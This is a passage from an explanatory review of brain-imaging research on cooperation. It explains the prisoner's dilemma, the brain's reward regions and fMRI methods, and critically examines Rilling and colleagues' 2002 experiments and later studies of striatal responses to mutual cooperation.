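# Reward signals in the brain during cooperation and giving: the nucleus accumbens, the prisoner's dilemma and the "warm glow"

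## What are the prisoner's dilemma, the brain's reward regions and fMRI?

People often cooperate with strangers, and give money to causes that will never benefit them, when they could keep more by refusing. Economists, biologists and philosophers have proposed many explanations, and since the early 2000s neuroscientists have added evidence from scanning people's brains while they play cooperative games for money or decide whether to donate to charity. The scans often show extra activity in the nucleus accumbens and connected regions, which also respond when a person wins money or tastes something pleasant. Some researchers conclude that cooperating and giving are rewarding in themselves, much as economists had supposed when they wrote of a "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from their own giving. Judging that conclusion requires some knowledge of the game used in the first experiments,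 the brain regions involved, and what functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual scanning method, can detect.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. What each earns depends on both choices. The first scanner study of the game, *A Neural Basis for Social Cooperation* (Rilling, Gutman and colleagues, 2002), used the payoffs below. The two-letter codes put the player's own choice first.

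| Outcome | Player earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| DC: player defects, partner cooperates | $3 | $0 |
| CC: both cooperate | $2 | $2 |
| DD: both defect | $1 | $1 |
| CD: player cooperates, partner defects | $0 | $3 |

If the partner cooperates, the player earns $2 by cooperating and $3 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player earns nothing by cooperating and $1 by defecting. Defecting earns a dollar more either way, so a player who cares only about their own earnings in that round should defect. If both players reason this way, they earn $1 each, when they could have earned $2 each by cooperating.

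Any dollar amounts create the dilemma as long as DC pays more than CC, CC more than DD, and DD more than CD. Experimenters usually also require CC to pay more than the average of DC and CD. Here that average is $1.50, so players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than players who cooperate steadily.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not settle into defecting every round. The mathematician John Nash pointed out that this didn't prove they were irrational, because playing a hundred rounds with the same partner is a different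 game from playing one.

Repetition changes the game because a player can respond to a partner's defection by defecting in later rounds. Over 20 rounds at the payoffs above, two steady cooperators earn $40 each and two steady defectors $20 each. In long games of known length, real players tend to cooperate until the final few rounds, although a well-known argument concludes that they should defect throughout. In the last round, neither player has any future to protect, so both should defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. One explanation for why players still cooperate is that the argument holds only if each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain, and so on. A small doubt about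 any of this can make early cooperation sensible.

When the players don't know which round will be the last, backward induction cannot start, and cooperation can earn more than defection. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability *p*, and that the partner plays Grim, a strategy that cooperates until the other player first defects and then defects for good. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *p*), so a player who always cooperates expects 2/(1 − *p*) dollars. A player who always defects gets $3 in the first round and $1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*) dollars. Cooperation earns as much as defection when *p* is one half and more when *p* is higher. At *p* = 3/4, for instance, cooperation earns $8 and defection $6.

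*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the general threshold, which is (DC − CC)/(DC − DD) in the notation used here. It also considers a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play Grim or always defect. For that player, the threshold at these payoffs rises from one half to two thirds, because cooperating risks earning nothing in the first round.

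Their survey pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of players cooperated in the opening round where the continuation probability was high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, against 14% where it was too low. In the first game the figures were 51% and 34%, so the gap roughly doubled with practice, mainly because people learned to stop cooperating where it was not worthwhile. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since about half of experienced players still defected when cooperation was worthwhile. The low figures also do not fit well with Wang, Yang and colleagues (2015), who in *Game Theory Paradigm* put mutual cooperation between strangers in single games at about half. Inexperience may account for part of the difference, but the survey deserves more weight because it has more data.

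Biologists call this kind of cooperation reciprocal altruism, which means helping another individual at some disadvantage to oneself when that individual is likely to return the help later. Robert Trivers set out the idea in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971) to explain how natural selection could favour such help between individuals who are not close relatives. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe a case in flycatchers, small birds that gather to drive off predators. Experimenters gave 32 pairs a choice between neighbours who had earlier helped them against an owl and neighbours who had not. Thirty pairs went to the aid of the neighbours who had helped, two stayed at their nests, and none went to the others.

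Such behaviour seems to be rare outside humans, and Rilling and colleagues list the conditions that theorists think it requires. Individuals must meet repeatedly, recognise one another and withhold help from those who fail to return it. They must also resist the temptation to take a favour and give nothing back, which means choosing a distant benefit over an immediate one. The brain's reward system could help with this last condition. If mutual cooperation felt good at the time, people would not need to calculate its long-run advantages to keep cooperating.

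### The reward regions

The striatum is a large structure deep in the brain with three main parts: the caudate, the putamen and the nucleus accumbens. The nucleus accumbens lies at the bottom, where the caudate and the putamen merge, and is the main part of the ventral striatum. Neurons in the midbrain send the chemical messenger dopamine to the whole striatum and to parts of the frontal lobe. These parts include the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobe and overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks how much a person values an option.

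The first evidence for a reward system came in the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would seek out electrical stimulation of certain places in their own brains. According to the introduction to *Brain activations associated with anticipation and delivery of monetary reward*, later researchers traced the effect to dopamine, and recordings from single cells in animals showed that neurons in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex changed their firing when rewards arrived.

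Brain scans extended these findings to people. In 2001 Gregory Berns and colleagues squirted fruit juice and water into volunteers' mouths and saw responses in the nucleus accumbens and orbitofrontal cortex, which were stronger when the volunteers could not predict the next squirt. Money and cues that promise money have similar effects, though they involve different parts of the striatum. *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* reports scans of people who were expecting to gain or to lose. The ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, responded far more to expected gains than to expected losses, while the caudate responded strongly to both. A caudate response to cooperation is therefore weaker evidence of reward than an accumbens response, since an expected loss could also produce it.

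Dopamine neurons respond to the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, rather than simply to how good the reward is. For example, a player in the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate, believing there is a 75% chance that the partner will too. The expected payoff is 0.75 × $2, or $1.50. If the partner cooperates, the player receives $2 and the prediction error is +$0.50. If the partner defects, the player receives nothing and the error is −$1.50. If the player had been certain that the partner would cooperate, the same $2 would have produced an error of zero.

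Recordings from animals fit this scheme well. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than predicted, do not change their firing when it matches the prediction, and fire less when it is worse. The decrease is harder to measure because the neurons already fire slowly. Not every neuron responds in the same way. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports recordings from 44 dopamine neurons in rats with intact brains. Thirteen fired significantly more for an unexpected reward, and seven fired significantly less when an expected reward failed to arrive. Both changes faded as the rats learned the new pattern.

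In experiments on cooperation, a player who has come to rely on a partner may therefore show little dopamine response to mutual cooperation while valuing each round as much as ever, so a weak signal does not prove that the outcome was unrewarding.

### How fMRI works

fMRI measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in one place become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the neurons use. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, and the scanner detects the difference. This is called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The signal does not measure dopamine, so researchers using fMRI alone can only infer dopamine release. Positron emission tomography uses a radioactive tracer to estimate dopamine release, and studies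 that combine it with fMRI have linked that release to the BOLD signal. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* reports that people with stronger BOLD responses in the midbrain and accumbens during a money task also released more dopamine in the accumbens.

The BOLD signal is slow, beginning to rise a second or two after the neurons become active, peaking at around five seconds and taking several more to subside. Experimenters deal with this partly by spacing events out. Rilling and colleagues made each round of their game last 21 seconds, with 12 for choosing and 9 for viewing the result, and took an image of the brain every 3 seconds. Even so, the response to one round's result can run into the next round's decision. Analysts try to separate the two with a statistical model. They predict the curve that each type of event should produce, then estimate how much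 to scale each curve so that their sum best fits the recorded signal.

They do this separately for every voxel, a block of brain a few millimetres across that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Most teams also blur the images slightly, which reduces noise and makes different people's brains easier to compare. Rilling and colleagues blurred theirs over about 8 millimetres. The nucleus accumbens is only about a centimetre across, so an apparent accumbens response may come partly from the caudate next to it. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies close to the air-filled sinuses, which distort the magnetic field and can wipe out the signal there.

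The raw BOLD level in a voxel means very little, because every part of the brain is active all the time. Researchers therefore report contrasts, the difference in signal between two conditions, and test whether the difference is consistent across participants. "The striatum was active during mutual cooperation" means that the signal in the striatum was higher after mutual cooperation than after some other condition, and the choice of that other condition matters a lot. For example, if researchers compare CC with the average of the other three outcomes, the player earns $2 in the first case and an average of $1.33 in the others, so some of the difference may reflect only the extra money. A contrast can also be positive because the signal fell in the comparison condition, without rising in the condition of interest. Even a clean contrast shows only a difference in blood oxygen. Concluding from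 it that the player felt pleasure is a further step, which critics call reverse inference.

A brain image contains tens of thousands of voxels, and each is tested separately. With 50,000 voxels and the conventional cut-off of *p* < 0.01, about 500 would pass by chance even if no voxel responded. One remedy is to correct for multiple tests. The strictest kind of correction keeps the chance of even one false positive in the image below 5%. A milder kind, the false discovery rate, limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. *Synchronized Drumming Enhances Activity in the Caudate and Facilitates Prosocial Commitment*, for example, contrasted a high monetary reward with none, using an uncorrected cut-off of *p* < 0.005, and then checked that every cluster also passed a 5% false discovery rate. The caudate passed, along with a dozen or so other areas, some of them more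 involved in movement and vision than in reward.

Rilling and colleagues instead scanned two groups and counted a voxel only if it passed *p* < 0.01 in both, ignoring clusters of fewer than five voxels. If the two tests were independent, about 5 voxels in 50,000 would pass both by chance. That is a reasonable safeguard, although blurring makes false positives clump together, so the minimum cluster size protects less than it seems to. With only 19 and 17 people in the groups, such a strict test can also easily miss a real but modest effect. In *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies*, Blank, Klucharev and Shestakova (2026) still find this weakness in many studies that scan people as they play games.

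A region-of-interest analysis reduces the number of tests. The researcher picks one or a few regions in advance, based on anatomy or earlier experiments, and tests only the signal there, often averaged over the region's voxels. *The Functional DRD3 Ser9Gly Polymorphism (rs6280) Is Pleiotropic* used this method to study dopamine release, choosing the ventral striatum and the middle of the caudate because the same team had previously found changes there when people won money unexpectedly. The method makes small effects easier to detect, but it cannot reveal anything outside the chosen regions. The regions must also be chosen independently of the result. A researcher who searches the whole brain for voxels that respond to cooperation, draws a region around them and then measures the response there in the same data will get an inflated figure, because the search has already selected voxels in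 which chance raised the signal.

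## What did the first scans of mutual cooperation find?

A year before the first brain scans of people playing the prisoner's dilemma, McCabe, Houser and colleagues (2001) published *A Functional Imaging Study of Cooperation in Two-Person Reciprocal Exchange*. They scanned volunteers playing trust games for cash against a person and against a computer that followed fixed, known probabilities. In the seven players who consistently tried to cooperate with the person, parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, were more active against the person than against the computer. Five players who did not cooperate showed no significant difference.

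The link between cooperation and the reward regions comes from two experiments that Rilling and colleagues published in a single 2002 paper, which has 1,059 citations in Scopus. Later work relies heavily on this paper, so its design and weaknesses matter.

### Two experiments with 36 women

All the players were women, because earlier studies had reported that men and women play the game differently, particularly when a man runs the experiment. Each woman first worked through a ten-minute tutorial, which pointed out that two players who consistently cooperated would each earn twice as much as two who consistently defected. She then took a short quiz to check that she understood the game. The experimenters told her to earn as much as she could and paid her in proportion to her total. The players therefore knew before the scan that mutual cooperation was the best joint result.

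In experiment 1, 19 women each completed four sessions of 20 rounds. In one session the partner was another woman, outside the scanner, who chose as she liked. In another the partner was a confederate, a woman working for the experimenters, who had to cooperate in the first round and to defect after any three consecutive rounds in which both had cooperated. The players did not know these rules. The confederate's session always came after the free partner's, because the team expected her defections to be more provoking after a friendlier game. In a third session the partner was a computer that defected in the first round and then copied the player's previous choice, a strategy called tit-for-tat. The remaining session was a lottery with no partner, in which the player picked one of four squares and the computer paid her $0, $1, $2 or $3 at random.

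Experiment 2 had 17 new players. Each woman played three sessions, all against the same computer program. The team calculated how often the free partners in experiment 1 had cooperated after each of the 16 possible combinations of results in the previous two rounds, and programmed the computer to cooperate with those probabilities. In two sessions the experimenters told the player that her partner was one of two women she had just met, and in the other that it was a computer. Any difference between the sessions should then come from what the player believed about her partner and how that belief changed her play.

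The program's only departure from its human model was to defect in rounds 18 to 20 whatever the player did, so that enough rounds would end in something other than mutual cooperation. One of the supposedly human sessions ran for three extra rounds, in which the program always cooperated, and the experimenters did not tell players how long that session would last.

Mutual cooperation (CC) was the most common result with every supposedly human partner, though it was a good deal less common with the confederate. The table gives the average number of CC rounds per session and the chance that one CC was immediately followed by another. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures for what followed a CC, and it matters when comparing the game with the lottery.

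| Partner | Rounds ending in CC | Chance that CC follows CC | Expected earnings in the round after CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free partner (experiment 1) | 11.2 of 20 | 79% | $1.95 |
| Confederate (experiment 1) | 6.4 of 20 | 47% | $1.39 |
| Supposed person, length not stated (experiment 2) | 11.9 of 23 | 82% | $1.80 |
| Supposed person, 20 rounds (experiment 2) | 9.9 of 20 | 77% | $1.75 |

The women in experiment 2 reached mutual cooperation less often when they thought they were playing a computer, although the program was identical. The paper's test of this difference has 19 degrees of freedom, which fits 20 rounds but not 17 players. The team may have compared the sessions round by round, in which case the test shows little about how consistent the difference was from woman to woman. The effect looks real, since *The Prisoner's Dilemma paradigm provides a neurobiological framework for the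 social decision* also reports a higher average cooperation rate against supposed humans (45.9) than against computers (34.1).

### How the team read the scans

The team analysed two parts of each 21-second round separately. The reaction period was the nine seconds when the screen showed the result. The decision period was the six seconds before the player pressed a button to cooperate or defect.

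Every contrast had to pass *p* < 0.01 in both experiments. The team computed each contrast for experiment 2 only in the voxels that had passed in experiment 1, so the size of each reported effect comes from experiment 2 alone.

The second experiment was a fairly independent check on the first, since the team scanned new players and used a different imaging angle and different settings. They changed the settings to recover some of the signal lost near the sinuses, around the orbitofrontal cortex.

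### The response to mutual cooperation

For the reaction period, Rilling and colleagues asked whether the signal depended on the player's choice, the partner's choice, or the combination. They tested each possibility with a contrast that adds the response to two outcomes and subtracts the response to the other two. The contrasts are easier to interpret after working out what each would equal if a region tracked only the dollars a player had just won ($2 for CC, $0 for CD, $3 for DC and $1 for DD).

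| Contrast | Calculation | Result if the signal tracked dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice | (CC + CD) − (DC + DD) | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Partner's choice | (CC + DC) − (CD + DD) | 5 − 1 = +4 |
| Interaction | (CC + DD) − (CD + DC) | 3 − 3 = 0 |

The interaction between the two players' choices had an effect in both experiments, but neither player's choice alone did. The signal was higher after CC and DD, when the choices matched, than after CD and DC. A region that tracked money would instead have shown a clear effect of the partner's choice and no interaction. The largest area lay in the lower front part of the striatum, including parts of the caudate and the nucleus accumbens, and in the neighbouring cingulate cortex. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex also responded. The areas were small, with eight voxels in the striatum and seven in the prefrontal cortex.

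That rules out the simplest explanation based on money, but a dislike of unequal pay would produce the same pattern, because CC and DD are the outcomes in which both players earn the same.

The interaction treats CC and DD alike, so the team then checked which of them was responsible. They examined the striatal voxel with the strongest effect in each session with a supposedly human partner in which all four outcomes had occurred. There were 61 such sessions, out of a possible 72 if every woman completed both of hers. CC gave the largest response in 30 of them, DD in 19, and CD and DC in six each. In 25 of the 30, the signal rose after CC, so the contrast was not merely due to the signal falling after the other outcomes. In the corresponding voxel in the orbitofrontal cortex, CC gave the largest response in 32 sessions, DD in 15, and CD and DC in seven each.

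The team concluded from these counts that the response to CC dominated the interaction. However, much of the pattern follows from how they chose the voxel. They picked it because CC and DD together exceeded CD and DC there, so CC and DD were bound to rank highest in many sessions, partly through noise. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrate this effect with simulated data in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not to C or D, selected the voxels where A exceeded D, and then compared A with B in the same data. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, when about five would be expected by chance. They also found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008.

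The selection does not obviously favour CC over DD, but the evidence that CC produced the larger response is thinner than the paper suggests. If the two were equally likely to come first, a split at least as uneven as the 30 to 19 in the striatum would occur by chance about 15% of the time. For the orbitofrontal voxel, which split 32 to 15, the figure is about 2%. Both percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because most women contributed two sessions and the calculation treats every session as independent. On the other hand, CC was usually the most frequent outcome, so its average response was the best measured, and noise alone would more often have pushed one of the rarer outcomes to the top. On balance, CC probably did produce the largest response, though this is more certain in the prefrontal cortex than in the striatum.

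CD often lowered the striatal signal, which fits the idea of a prediction error, because a player who cooperates expects her partner to do the same and doesn't get the reward she expected. The signal also tended to fall after DC, which is harder to explain because DC pays $3, the most a player can get. Rilling and colleagues suggest that women who defected to protect themselves felt guilty when they found that their partner had cooperated. That is possible, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

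The team next compared CC directly with the average of the other three outcomes. The effects in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were larger in this comparison, and the prefrontal effect extended upwards into the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, an area behind the forehead that researchers often link to emotion. The strongest effect in the brain was in the parietal cortex, which is near the top of the head and is not one of the reward regions. Its peak *t*-value, which measures how large an effect is relative to its variation between people, was 6.45, against 5.35 for the striatum and 4.03 for the prefrontal cortex. Only the parietal and striatal effects remained significant after a further correction for the number of voxels inside the mask.

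The parietal area handles sensations from the body. Rilling and colleagues connect it with a theory that emotions depend on the brain's picture of the body's state, so the activity might reflect how cooperation felt. That may be right, but the area's prominence shows how much the paper's conclusion depends on prior interest in reward, because a reader with no expectations would have started with the parietal cortex.

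Timing also complicates the comparison of CC with the other outcomes. In experiment 2 the program's forced defections all came in rounds 18 to 20, and in experiment 1 players defected more as the end approached. The comparison is therefore partly between the earlier game and its last few rounds, when a player may be disappointed or tired. The team removed any steady drift in the signal over the session, which corrects for some of this but not for a sudden change of mood near the end.

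### Persistence and satisfaction

If mutual cooperation is rewarding, people with a stronger response to it should be keener to keep it going. Rilling and colleagues tested this in experiment 2. For each of the 17 women, they measured how much the striatal response to CC exceeded the response to the other outcomes, and how often one CC was followed by another. The two measures were correlated (*r* = 0.70, *p* = 0.002). The voxel in the orbitofrontal cortex showed no such relation.

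The estimate is imprecise because the study had only 17 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.88, so the striatal response could account for anywhere from a tenth to more than three quarters of the variation in persistence. One strength of the design is that all the women played against the same program, so differences in how long cooperation lasted came mostly from their own choices and the program's chance moves, and hardly at all from having a friendlier partner.

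The correlation doesn't show the direction of cause and effect. A strong reward response may make a woman keep cooperating. Alternatively, a woman who has settled into cooperation may come to expect it, so that an unexpected defection lowers her striatal signal more. Because the measure is the difference between CC and the other outcomes, a larger drop after CD would raise it just as a stronger response to CC would.

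In interviews after the scan, most players described mutual cooperation as the most satisfying outcome, even though DC paid a dollar more. Some said they felt guilty about profiting at the partner's expense. Others expected the partner to retaliate, which would cost them money over the whole game. The paper gives no counts or ratings, so we can't tell how many women gave each reason. A player who feels guilty cares about her partner, or at least about how she has treated her, but one who fears retaliation may care only about her own total. The interviews therefore support the claim that CC was satisfying, but they don't show that the satisfaction was social.

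### Was it the money?

The team included the lottery to address the most obvious objection, that the reward regions were responding to the $2 a player earned from CC. In experiment 1, the difference in response between winning $2 and winning some other amount was greater with a human partner than in the lottery, in both the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. The team properly tested the difference between these two effects. But experiment 2 had no lottery, so it could not confirm this result, and a single uncorrected test at *p* < 0.01 lets through many more false positives than requiring the result in both experiments.

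The two sums of $2 were also not worth the same to the player. In the lottery, the result of one round says nothing about the next, which is worth $1.50 on average whatever has just happened. In the game, CC tends to lead to more CC. With the free partner, the round after a CC ended in CC 79% of the time, in DC 11%, in CD 6% and in DD 4%. The expected earnings for that round were:

0.79 × $2 + 0.11 × $3 + 0.06 × $0 + 0.04 × $1 = $1.95

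A player who saw CC had therefore won $2 and could expect about 45 cents more in the next round than a lottery player could, with further gains likely after that. A brain region that responds to money and to signs of future money would respond more strongly to CC than to a lottery win, even if the player had no interest in her partner.

The confederate kept breaking off cooperation, so the expected payoff in the round after CC with her was only $1.39, less than in the lottery. If expected income explained the striatal response to CC, the response should have been much weaker with her than with the free partner, whereas if cooperation was rewarding for its own sake, the drop should have been smaller. Rilling and colleagues pooled the two sessions and do not report them separately, so this can't be checked. Weighted by how often CC occurred in each session, the expected payoff comes to about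 $1.75, so the future income to be expected from CC was probably modest on average, though still present.

The lottery also differed from the game in that a win was pure luck, because players could not tell a good square from a bad one. In the game, a player whose cooperation was returned had judged someone correctly. A better control would have kept a risky choice and a stream of future earnings while removing the partner. Another way to avoid the problem of future income is to have people play each partner only once, as in *Opposing BOLD responses to reciprocated and unreciprocated altruism in putative reward pathways* (2004).

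### Was it the partner?

The computer sessions come closer to that better control, because the player still chooses without knowing the partner's answer and still earns more by continuing to cooperate. In both experiments, mutual cooperation with a computer activated parts of the orbitofrontal cortex that mutual cooperation with a supposed person had activated. In experiment 1, this overlap appeared only when the team relaxed the threshold to *p* < 0.05, perhaps partly because they had not yet adjusted the scanner settings for this area. Mutual cooperation with a computer did not, in either experiment, activate the parts of the striatum or the rostral anterior cingulate that mutual cooperation with a supposed person had. The team therefore suggests that the responses in those two areas may be specific to human partners.

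The result is suggestive because, in experiment 2, the "person" and the computer were the same program. But the team did not test whether the striatum responded more to CC with a person than to CC with a computer. They found that the effect passed the threshold with the person and not with the computer, which does not establish a difference, since an effect can miss the threshold narrowly. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 in which the researchers needed to compare two effects. In 78 the researchers tested the difference properly, and in 79 they made this mistake at least once. It is especially common with brain maps, where a patch of colour that appears in one picture and not in another looks like a difference.

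Two features of the study made activity in the striatum less likely to reach significance with a computer partner. Each woman played two sessions with supposedly human partners and only one with a computer, so the computer results rest on half as much data. In experiment 2, the women also reached mutual cooperation less often with the computer, which left fewer of those rounds to average. The team also looked for computer effects only at voxels that had already reached significance with a human partner, where chance had probably inflated the human result.

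Rilling and colleagues could have tested the computer comparison by the method they had used for the lottery. *Neural correlate of human reciprocity in social interactions* later crossed the two factors to test directly whether the effect of the outcome depended on the partner's identity. It found that it did in the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe that researchers usually associate with emotion. Later accounts of the 2002 result tend to omit that the team had not measured this difference. Luo (2018), in *The Neural Basis of and a Common Neural Circuitry in Different Types*, describes the ventral striatum as active in mutual cooperation with a partner "as compared to playing with a computer partner".

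### Deciding to return cooperation

Besides players' reactions to results, Rilling and colleagues looked at brain activity just before each choice. They sorted the choices into four types according to what the partner had done in the previous round and what the player was about to do. They then compared cooperating after the partner had cooperated with the average of the other three types, which were defecting after cooperation, cooperating after defection and defecting after defection.

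Choosing to return cooperation went with more activity in the caudate on both sides, in the rostral anterior cingulate and in a strip of cortex that receives sensations from the body. The caudate and cingulate areas partly overlapped those that responded to CC. The contrast concerns only reciprocating, though it is sometimes taken to mean that deciding to cooperate is rewarding. A woman who cooperated after her partner had defected, hoping to restart cooperation, was in the comparison group. The analysis excludes the opening round, in which a player must decide whether to trust someone who has not yet done anything, because no round comes before it. The contrast also mixes women continuing a run of cooperation with women who had just defected on a cooperative partner and were now making up for it.

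It is also hard to separate brain activity related to the decision from the response to the previous result. On average the women pressed the button 3.4 seconds into the round, so a window of six seconds before the press includes about the last 2.6 seconds of the previous result's display. A player who is about to return cooperation has usually just seen a CC, and because the BOLD signal is slow, part of the activity before her choice may be a response to that result. Rilling and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have separated the two. Separating them would need a longer and more variable gap between result and choice.

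The researchers expected the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to be involved in these decisions because people with damage there make poor personal decisions and have trouble waiting for a larger reward. The region responded strongly in experiment 2 but did not pass the statistical threshold in the combined analysis, so the data only partly support this idea.

### What Rilling and colleagues concluded

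Rilling and colleagues hypothesize that the reward regions help people resist the temptation to defect, which pays an extra dollar now but costs more later. On this view, mutual cooperation is pleasant at the time, and the pleasure reinforces it, as food reinforces whatever an animal did to get it. The researchers also mention that the same regions might hold back the impulse to defect, and the data do not distinguish the two mechanisms.

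Emory University's press release, *Brain Imaging Studies Reveal Biological Basis for Human Cooperation*, went further than the paper. In it Gregory Berns, one of the team, said that the study showed for the first time that cooperation is "intrinsically rewarding to the human brain". James Rilling kept to the paper's wording and said that reward "may" be what motivates people to persist. Cooperation is intrinsically rewarding only if people find it rewarding apart from what it brings them, but in these experiments mutual cooperation always brought $2, and usually the prospect of more. Berns added that the drive to cooperate was "biologically embedded", either through genes or through upbringing. A brain scan of an adult cannot show which, and any lasting habit would be biologically embedded in this sense.

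In their paper, Rilling and colleagues offer two other interpretations of the striatal response. It may mark the success of any risky decision, since cooperating is a gamble on another person's choice and mutual cooperation means the gamble has succeeded. Or it may reflect warm feelings towards the partner, a sense of trust and comradeship that strengthens cooperation without any thought of future gain. They connect this second interpretation with the view, which Trivers and the economist Robert Frank had put forward, that emotions such as liking and guilt evolved because they keep reciprocal relationships going.

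If the striatum responds to gambles that pay off, it should also respond to mutual cooperation with a computer, since that is a gamble too. If it responds to comradeship, it should respond much less to a computer. The missing striatal response with computers therefore favours comradeship, but only weakly, because the team never tested whether the response differed between human and computer partners.

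## Do reward regions respond to choosing cooperation or to the partner's answer?

In a round of the prisoner's dilemma, a reward region could respond when the player chooses, while the player waits, or when the player learns what the partner did. The 2002 experiments ran these moments close together, so activity from one round's result could carry over into the next round's choice. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma paradigm provides a neurobiological framework for the social decision* (2021), Khalil Thompson and colleagues counted at least 42 fMRI studies of the game, eight of which gave players a new partner for every round. Researchers had usually examined either the choice or the result, and had rarely studied the wait between them.

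If people enjoy cooperating for its own sake, their reward regions should be more active when they decide to cooperate, before the partner has answered. If they enjoy learning that the partner cooperated too, the response should come with the answer and be larger when the answer was in doubt.

### Learning the partner's answer

James Rilling, Alan Sanfey and others scanned 19 people as they played a series of single games with partners outside the scanner. *Opposing BOLD responses to reciprocated and unreciprocated altruism in putative reward pathways* reports that the signal in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose when a partner returned the player's cooperation and fell when the partner defected. Because players met each partner only once, expecting more money from the same partner cannot explain the response. A partner's cooperation might still improve a player's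 opinion of people in general, but that would affect future earnings much less.

A signal that rises when the partner cooperates and falls when the partner defects looks like a reward prediction error. A player who cooperates cannot be sure what the partner will do, so cooperation from the partner is better than expected and defection is worse than expected.

Rilling, Sanfey and their colleagues suggested that people use such signals to learn who will return a favour. But a region that responded only to money would show the same pattern, because a player who cooperates always earns more when the partner does too. To rule this out, researchers need to look at the rounds in which the player defects and the partner cooperates, when the player earns the most.

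Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *The Neural Responses to Social Cooperation in Gain and Loss Context*, compared all four outcomes. Twenty-five women each played 80 single-round games, each with a different woman whose photograph appeared first. In 40 games the players could gain money, and in the other 40 they could lose it from an initial payment of 100 yuan. The women believed that the researchers had collected the partners' choices beforehand, but there were no real partners, and the researchers had set the answers so that half were cooperative in each condition. The brain analysis excluded three women who never cooperated, or never defected, in at least one condition and four who moved too much in the scanner, leaving 18.

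The team measured the signal inside two spheres centred where Rilling's groups had found the strongest responses to mutual cooperation. Taking the locations from other people's data avoids the circularity that weakened the 2002 comparison of CC with DD. But each sphere was 20 millimetres across, about twice the width of the nucleus accumbens, so it also included neighbouring tissue.

When the women were playing for gains, the ventral striatum responded more to CC than to any other outcome, including DC. When they were playing to limit losses, its responses to the four outcomes did not differ significantly. The effect of the outcome on the ventral striatum depended significantly on the condition (*p* = 0.006). The orbitofrontal cortex responded most to CC in both conditions. The women's ratings matched the orbitofrontal pattern, with the most happiness after CC and the most guilt and shame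 after DC in both conditions.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the missing striatal response in the loss games. A region that responds to cooperation for its own sake should respond whether the players stand to gain or lose money. The partner's cooperation was also better than the alternative, so it should have produced a positive prediction error. The most likely reason is that the ventral striatum responds much less to money saved than to money gained. If so, its response to CC depends partly on the money. There were also less data from the loss games. The women cooperated in 34% of the loss games and 46% of the gain games, which works out at about seven CC rounds each in the loss games and nine in the gain games.

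Two experiments in which people played repeatedly with the same partners found no striatal response to mutual cooperation. In *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007) scanned 30 people from a university community, leaving nine seconds between the choice and the result and another nine before the next round. Compared with the average of the other outcomes, the signal during mutual cooperation was lower in the insula, a fold of cortex that often responds to unpleasant events, and in parts of the frontal and visual cortex, but it was not higher in the striatum.

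The design may explain this. The partner was a program that always cooperated after the player had cooperated, so someone who kept cooperating soon had no reason to doubt the next answer. If the striatum responds to good surprises, it would have responded only weakly to the partner's cooperation.

That explanation does not fit the results of Thompson and colleagues. Their 31 participants played against programs they believed were people. The programs cooperated in about two-thirds of the rounds in which the participant cooperated and in about 40% of the others. The partner's answer was therefore uncertain, yet no region was more active when the partner cooperated than when the partner defected. There was also no region that was more active when the two choices matched than when they differed, the comparison that produced the striatal result in 2002. The precuneus, an area towards the back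 of the brain that researchers connect with thinking about oneself, was more active when the partner defected and when the choices differed.

Thompson and colleagues may have missed activity in the accumbens because their statistical test counted an effect only if a large enough cluster of neighbouring voxels passed together, which a small structure can easily fail to do. They wondered whether they had blurred their images too much or set the payoffs too low to excite participants, but neither explanation is convincing, because the 2002 team used the same blurring and payoffs. Thompson's team also did not compare CC alone with the other outcomes. Their result makes a strong, dependable striatal response less likely, but they could have missed a modest one.

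### Getting to know a partner

If the reward response depends on surprise, it should change as people learn what to expect from each other. King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues (2005) looked for such a change in *Getting to Know You*, using a trust game. In each round, one player, the investor, received $20 and could send any part of it to the other, the trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to send back. Forty-eight pairs played ten rounds anonymously while the team scanned both players at once.

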